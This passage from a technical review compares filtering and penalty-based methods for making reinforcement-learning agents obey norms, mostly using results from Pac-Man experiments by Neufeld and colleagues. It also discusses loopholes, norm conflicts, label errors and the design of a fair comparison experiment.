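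Alcaraz tested the tolerance on a simulated taxi in a small grid, where a shortcut crossed one tile of pavement that the taxi was forbidden to enter. With a tolerance of 1, the taxi took the shortcut and earned more reward than the strict taxi, which avoided it. The tolerance worked as intended in this simple case, but because the shortcut had only one forbidden tile, the test couldn't show whether the taxi would keep using its tolerance to commit one violation after another.

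Another taxi experiment shows that reward can influence an agent that breaks no norms. A late taxi with a passenger was allowed to exceed the speed limit in the evening, and the agent learned to wait until then to collect its passenger. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". Strict priority doesn't prevent it, because the agent is using an exception in the norms.

### Other recent methods

*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods for relying on thresholds that designers must tune by hand to the scale of the rewards. Methods that filter a list of actions also can't handle continuous choices, such as the angle of a steering wheel. To avoid both problems, *LPPG-RL* changes the policy directly. Before each change that would improve a lower-priority objective, the algorithm removes the part that would harm a higher-priority one.

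*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps a tolerance but applies it to planning with a known model. The planner first minimises the highest-priority cost, which is typically the largest single cost along the route. It keeps all actions within a small margin of the best, then chooses among them to minimise the next cost.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a related idea to train a system that generates scientific ideas. It checks each idea against five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward counts all nine items. Combining ranked objectives into one number can easily reverse their intended order. If each item is worth one point, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7, while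 one that meets all five primary items earns only 5.

### Searching for penalties

For their larger version of Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues gave up both strict priority and the exact calculation of penalties, which would have taken too much computing power. Instead, they tried many sets of penalties, trained agents with each, and kept the set whose agents behaved best. The designer defines "best" with a scoring function, which can use anything the designer can measure over a run. The policy with the highest score is called an approximately ideal policy.

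Their own function is

score(π) = E[ G / r_max ] + Σᵢ b^k(i) · E[ 1 − violᵢ / maxᵢ ]

G is the task reward from a game, and r_max is the highest possible reward. For each norm i, violᵢ is the number of violations in a game, maxᵢ is the largest possible number, and k(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Each norm contributes b^k(i) if the agent never breaks it and 0 if the agent breaks it as often as possible. If b is 10, a norm at rank 2 can contribute up to 100 points and a norm at rank 1 up to 10, while task reward contributes at most 1.

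The search uses hyperparameter optimisation, a standard way of tuning a learning algorithm's settings in which the results of earlier trials guide later ones. Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of norms, with penalties between 50 and 5,000. In each trial, they trained five agents and tested each on 1,000 games. Training an agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with that much training would take about 2,500 core-hours.

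When tried on the travelling merchant, the search found different penalties from the exact method, which looks for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same behaviour. This is encouraging, though a search over 100 samples isn't guaranteed to find the best penalties.

### Eating a ghost early and eating no ghosts

The hardest test combined two norms that Pac-Man can't both obey in a normal game. The higher-ranked norm requires it to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and the lower-ranked one forbids eating ghosts. The best compromise is to eat one ghost before that point and no others.

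Neufeld and colleagues compared deep Q-networks (DQN) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They also tested two variations. In one, Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost, which removes the conflict. In the other, Pac-Man must stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The results are averages over 20 agents, each tested on 10,000 games:

| Norms | Algorithm | Games that broke the early-ghost norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
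|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a ghost early, eat no ghosts | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| The same, but blue ghosts are allowed | PPO | 4.8% | 0.40 | 86.4% |
| | DQN | 17.3% | 0.21 | 89.4% |
| The same as the first, plus a pause after eating | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |
| | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |

PPO came close to the best compromise in the first test. It ate about one ghost per game, and more than one in only 5.6% of games.

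DQN played much worse than its violation counts suggest. It obeyed the early-ghost norm in 59.4% of games but ate a ghost in at most 9.3%. In about half of its games, then, it neither ate a ghost nor broke the norm, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. Like the car in the garage, it avoided both violations by scoring so little. DQN improved when the researchers added the norm about pausing, even though the original conflict remained, so the conflict alone doesn't explain its failure.

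In the version that allowed blue ghosts, the researchers also tested another set of penalties. With these, DQN broke the early-ghost norm in only 7.8% of games and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game, while its average score fell only slightly. These penalties did better on the researchers' scoring function than the ones their search had selected. Five agents per trial may be too few to identify the best penalties reliably.

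### Learning from images

In these tests, the agents received a list of facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the maze, along with the states of the automata that track the norms. With only the ban on eating ghosts, these agents ate fewer than one ghost per 1,000 games. Sparing only the orange ghost was harder, because both ghosts turn pale when scared. When the early-ghost norm was the only one, the agents broke it in 13.9% of games.

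Training failed when the early-ghost norm was combined with any restriction on eating ghosts. The researchers attribute this to the delay between a decision and its penalty. Pac-Man immediately receives a penalty for eating a ghost, but it receives the penalty for not eating one only once its score reaches 100, perhaps many moves later. The agent has trouble connecting the delayed penalty with the missed opportunity, so it mostly learns that eating ghosts is bad. The researchers suggest guiding the agent with intermediate rewards, but existing techniques would need adapting to norms.

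### What the choice of b decides

Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of b on the norms that allow Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. They used their existing results, without training new agents, to calculate which penalties would have scored best for each b. A larger b slightly reduced violations of the early-ghost norm but led to many more violations of the lower-ranked ban on eating the orange ghost. They conclude that relaxing strict priority can give better results overall. Someone who considers the early-ghost norm absolute would disagree, since even a slight reduction in its violations would then justify the additional orange-ghost violations.

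Choosing b therefore means choosing how much of one objective to give up for another. In this test, the early-ghost norm had rank 2 and the ban on eating the orange ghost had rank 1. With b at 10, the penalty for breaking the early-ghost norm is 100 points. Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost at most twice in a game, so the penalty each time is 10/2 = 5 points. The designer has accepted a ratio of 20 to 1 rather than 10 to 1 because the formula divides violations by their maximum number. If the maze had more power pellets, the ratio would change even if b and the ranks stayed the same.

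The designer has also decided how norms compare with reward. In the version with no exception for blue ghosts, Pac-Man can eat up to four forbidden ghosts, so with the same ranks each one subtracts 10/4 = 2.5 points. Eating one ghost early and then winning earns less than 1 point more task reward than losing at the start. An agent that never reaches 100 points breaks neither norm, so it scores higher than one that plays well. Playing well would score higher only if b were below about 4.

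A low b can make the learner accept dangerous risks for reward. If avoiding collisions has rank 1 and b is 10, a car scores higher for making a trip with maximum reward than for staying in the garage whenever the chance of a collision is below 10%. At rank 2, the limit is 1%. To lower it to one in a million, the designer would need b^k to equal a million, for instance by moving collisions to rank 6. The car would then stay in the garage at any higher risk.

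## Filtering actions or learning from penalties: what the tests show

Suppose the courier's van can reach a customer in 10 minutes by a private road or in 14 minutes by public roads. A van that learned its routes without norms sets off on the shorter one. After 6 minutes it comes to the private road, where the filter removes the option of driving on. It has to go back to the start and take the public roads, so the trip takes 6 + 6 + 14 = 26 minutes. A van trained with penalties for using private roads would have taken the 14-minute route from the start.

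Neufeld made this argument in 2022 about a self-driving car, and Neufeld's 2024 paper strengthened it by making the approach to the private road one-way. The filtered car then loses time and also has to break a rule, whether it drives on or reverses. This happens even though the filter works correctly at every step, because the mistake was made several junctions earlier.

A penalty learner has a weakness too: it relies on estimates that can be wrong, so it may break a norm even when a lawful action is available. A filter instead checks the norms before every action. Which method works better therefore depends partly on whether more violations occur in dilemmas or when a lawful action is available.

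### Where the filter's violations come from

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative supervisor in a Pac-Man maze of 20 by 11 cells with two ghosts, under a ban on eating ghosts. One of the two trained agents they used had learned to chase scared ghosts for points. The other had learned to avoid all ghosts because it couldn't tell scared ones from dangerous ones.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games without the filter | With the filter | Games won without the filter | With the filter |
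|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chases scared ghosts | 1,740 | 43 | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Avoids all ghosts | 67 | 20 | 90.5% | 91.4% |

According to Neufeld, all the remaining violations happened in dilemmas, positions where Pac-Man can't avoid breaking the ban. Neufeld and colleagues had proved that this maze allows only two kinds. Pac-Man is either in a passage between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with a scared ghost blocking the way out. If there are three or more ways out, two ghosts can't block them all. The dead-end case came up only once in 2,000 games.

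This result follows largely from the filter's design, since the filter never allows a violation when a lawful action exists. It is still informative, because foresight might prevent the violations that remain. The table suggests that many of them were preventable, since under the same filter, the agent that avoided ghosts ate fewer than half as many as the one that chased them.

An agent that keeps learning under a filter might learn to seek out dilemmas. In one test, the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it had eaten one. It broke the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra reward drew the agent into more positions where it had to eat a ghost. The mechanism is plausible, but the difference between 55 violations and the 43 under the plain ban could easily be due to chance.

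### Filter, penalties or both

Neufeld's 2022 paper compares the two methods directly. The first test used a Pac-Man game on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost and 11 food pellets. The best possible score without eating the ghost was 599. The norms indirectly banned eating the ghost by requiring Pac-Man to be benevolent and specifying that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

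| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| With penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

With the filter alone, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but lost more than half its games, because it had learned its Q-values without the filter. Neufeld and colleagues explain that when the filter removes the best move, the second-best may be to stand still. Pac-Man then waits for the situation to change, and a ghost may eat it first.

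With penalties alone, Pac-Man played well but ate 142 ghosts. The same agent ate only one when the filter was on, so it could have avoided nearly all of these violations by choosing a different move at the time. The one ghost it ate with the filter on was the kind of accident described earlier, in which Pac-Man and the ghost reach the power pellet together. The proof that penalty learning minimises violations assumes correct Q-values, and 9,000 games were evidently too few to learn them for every position.

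The combination did well because each method made up for the other's weakness. Training with penalties taught Pac-Man to play in a way that rarely called for a forbidden move, so the filter seldom had to intervene. When the agent did misjudge a move, the filter caught it. The combined agent scored 6 points more than the unrestrained one, which means little when a win and a loss are about 1,000 points apart.

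Neufeld then repeated the comparison in a larger maze with two ghosts and 300 training games. The penalty learner here summed penalties and reward, because the version that gave penalties strict priority never left its starting position.

| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
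| Task reward only | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| With penalties | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| With penalties | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

This time the filter didn't reduce the number of wins. Neufeld concludes that penalties work better than the filter alone, but the counts of ghosts eaten, 34 with penalties and 43 with the filter, are too close to support this. Counts of that size typically vary by six or seven from one batch of games to the next. Training with penalties halved the number of ghosts that Pac-Man ate under the filter, from 43 to 21. That difference is harder to put down to chance, and since the filter was on in both cases, it gives a rough measure of how much foresight helps. Neufeld reports no repeated training runs for either maze, so another agent trained in the same way might do better or worse.

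A further test favours the filter. Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, which left only the orange one off limits. In 1,000 games, the filtered agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. The penalty learner still avoided both, because its description of the game gave the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours. After Neufeld added the colours, the learner ate 813 blue ghosts but also 20 orange ones. With only one forbidden ghost, Pac-Man can no longer be caught between two, so foresight helps little and an exact check at each step matters more. The penalty learner did win more games (94.4% against 89.1%), but the filtered agent played without the colour information.

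### The 2026 comparison

In a paper for a July 2026 conference, Neufeld and colleagues compared agents that learn from penalties with policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, two methods that repair a learned policy by planning ahead. The agents played in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Without norms, they ate about 3.7 ghosts per game.

These are the results with a ban on eating any ghost:

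| Method | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalties | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| DQN with penalties | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 825 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 793 |

When the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, the results were closer:

| Method | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
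| PPO with penalties | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.03 | 88% | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.05 | 74% | 900 |
| DQN with penalties | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |

Under the full ban, PPO committed about a twelfth as many violations as OFTEN-DEEPRL. When eating blue ghosts was permitted, OFTEN-DEEPRL committed more violations than PPO but fewer than DQN, the other penalty learner. PPO's low count is less impressive here because it made little use of the permission, eating 0.73 blue ghosts per game while DQN ate 1.9. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Leaving a permitted ghost alone is not a violation, but it helps explain why PPO scored 250 points less than DQN.

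The comparison is limited because Neufeld and colleagues took the figures for OFTEN-DEEPRL and policy fixes from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues without rerunning those methods. They also gave their own agents more training, between 2.5 and 20 million steps depending on the norms and the algorithm. However, a training step takes much longer for the other two methods, which have to run a planner.

The test didn't include the normative supervisor. Neufeld and colleagues cite its earlier results of 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game, but those come from the larger maze, where they say ghosts are easier to avoid, and from agents with a simpler learning method. They also didn't add a filter to DQN or PPO. So the 2026 results are good evidence that penalties can compete with planned repairs, but they don't show whether a filter would improve the new agents as it improved the old ones.

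All of these results come from Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues name autonomous driving, which involves many more norms, as future work.

### Violations during training

The averages describe trained agents, but an agent that learns from penalties has to break norms first. Neufeld and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred during training. Suppose the DQN agent ate 1,000 ghosts before it learned not to. At 0.009 violations per game, the trained agent would need about 111,000 games to eat as many.

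Violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, but they would matter for a van that learned on real streets. A filter that the courier switched on only after training wouldn't prevent them, so the filter has to run during training. In the 2022 tests, the filtered agents had trained with no norms, so they had even less reason to avoid violations while learning. When an earlier agent trained with a filter in a small maze, it learned to exploit the power-pellet loophole, but it received no penalties. An agent trained with both a filter and penalties might not learn to do this.

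### Changing a norm after training

A filter can apply a new norm immediately, whereas the restraining bolts in the 2026 test need retraining, as the article on AIhub points out. Training DQN to obey the ban on eating ghosts took 2.5 million steps, or roughly 40 minutes on one processor core at the speed Neufeld and colleagues report. If the designer also had to search for new penalties, with 100 trials of five agents each, the total would be about 310 core-hours.

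But a new norm can make a filtered agent play much worse. Neufeld and colleagues tried to keep Pac-Man out of dilemmas by banning it from the cells with power pellets, since ghosts become edible only after it eats one. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 90.7% to 13.9%, even though it doesn't need the power pellets to finish the game.

Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. The banned cells acted as extra walls and created four new places where a ghost could trap Pac-Man. The policy also kept recommending moves into those cells, so Pac-Man often stood still when the filter removed those moves. When the researchers banned whole regions around the power pellets, including the food there, Pac-Man lost every game.

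How well a filter handles a new norm depends on how much the norm disrupts the agent's learned behavior. Permission to eat blue ghosts caused no disruption because the agent's policy already favored eating them. When a norm closes off an important route, the filter is better used as a stopgap to keep the agent compliant while a new policy trains.

### Finding out why a violation happened

Neufeld notes that the supervisor's event recorder requires no extra computation, because it saves information the supervisor has already computed. A penalty learner keeps no such record, and its Q-values don't show which norm an action would break.

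A learned violation is harder to investigate. Someone has to notice that something went wrong, then give the state and action to the theorem prover. If the prover finds no violation, either the complaint was mistaken or the norms are too permissive. In the second case, the designer has to correct the norms and retrain the agent from scratch. If the prover finds a violation, the designer knows which norm the agent broke but not why it learned to break it.

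Neufeld proposes calling the supervisor only when the agent picks an action with a recorded violation. This would provide similar reports with fewer calls, but it would miss violations that the agent never tried in training. The restraining bolts' automata can also keep running alongside the trained agent, so a designer could log every violation with its norm and time. The log wouldn't show whether the agent had a lawful alternative.

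Records also reveal faults that a good average can hide. Neufeld and colleagues discovered the power-pellet loophole because an agent with 100 training games ate a forbidden blue ghost once in 100 test games. After 250 training games, the agent ate none in 1,000 test games. If the researchers had tested only the better-trained agent, they would have seen a perfect score and missed the gap in the norms.

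### Wrong labels, missing models and slow answers

Both methods depend on labels such as "red light" or "private road". Neufeld and colleagues assume the labels are correct, and warn that errors would cause missed or undeserved penalties, which could slow learning and make the final policy worse. With a filter, each error takes effect immediately. If a camera mistakes a public road for a private one, the filter blocks a lawful turn, and the opposite mistake lets a violation through.

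A learner can average out some random errors in the labels. Suppose the labels miss 10% of violations and wrongly report one at 5% of lawful steps. The average penalty is then 0.9 for an unlawful step and 0.05 for a lawful one, so the learner can still tell them apart. But false reports add up over a long route. Suppose the van can take one step on a private road or a lawful detour that is 20 steps longer. Ignoring discounting, the detour's 21 steps bring an average total penalty of 1.05, compared with 0.9 for the private road, so a van that puts norms first would choose the private road.

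Averaging doesn't help with systematic errors. If a tree always hides the same sign, the learner never receives a penalty there and the filter never blocks the turn. The filter is easier to repair, since it works as soon as someone corrects the label, while the learner needs more training. Once trained, however, the learner may need no labels for a simple ban, because its Q-values already reflect the penalties. For a norm with a deadline, it still needs labels to track whether the obligation is pending.

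Filtering and learning can both work without a model of the environment. The normative supervisor needs no model, and neither do restraining bolts if the designer searches for penalties by training agents. Policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL need an abstract model because they plan ahead. A penalty learner instead learns the later effects of its actions from experience, which helps when nobody can write a good model but is a drawback when experience is dangerous to collect.

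Filtering also takes time whenever the agent acts. On a laptop, with theories of at most about 50 rules, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions. In a dilemma, the search for the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at worst. A car at 50 kph travels about 1.6 metres in 114 milliseconds, and the delay would come when the car had no lawful option left. A precomputed table would remove most of this delay, but only if the norms involve few enough labels.

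### An experiment to settle the dispute

A fair test would give every agent the same maze, learning algorithm and training budget. Some agents would train on task reward alone, some with penalties, and some with both penalties and a filter. Each would then play with the filter off and with it on. The norms should include a ban, a permission, a conflict and a contrary-to-duty obligation, since testing only a ban shows little about how either method handles exceptions or dilemmas.

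The researchers would count violations during and after training, and use the theorem prover to check whether a lawful action had been available each time. They would then change a norm and measure how many violations each agent committed and how much reward it lost before it adjusted. Finally, they would repeat the test with errors in 1%, 5% and 10% of the labels.

Researchers could do the first part soon, because Neufeld and colleagues have published their code and trained models. At PPO's rate of 0.005 violations per game, their 200,000 test games contain about 1,000 violations to classify. If a lawful action was available in most of these cases, adding the supervisor should prevent most violations, as it did in the small grid in 2022. If most happened in dilemmas, the supervisor would help little, and the agents would need better foresight. Running the same test in a driving simulator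 with one-way approaches to private roads would show whether the result holds outside Pac-Man.
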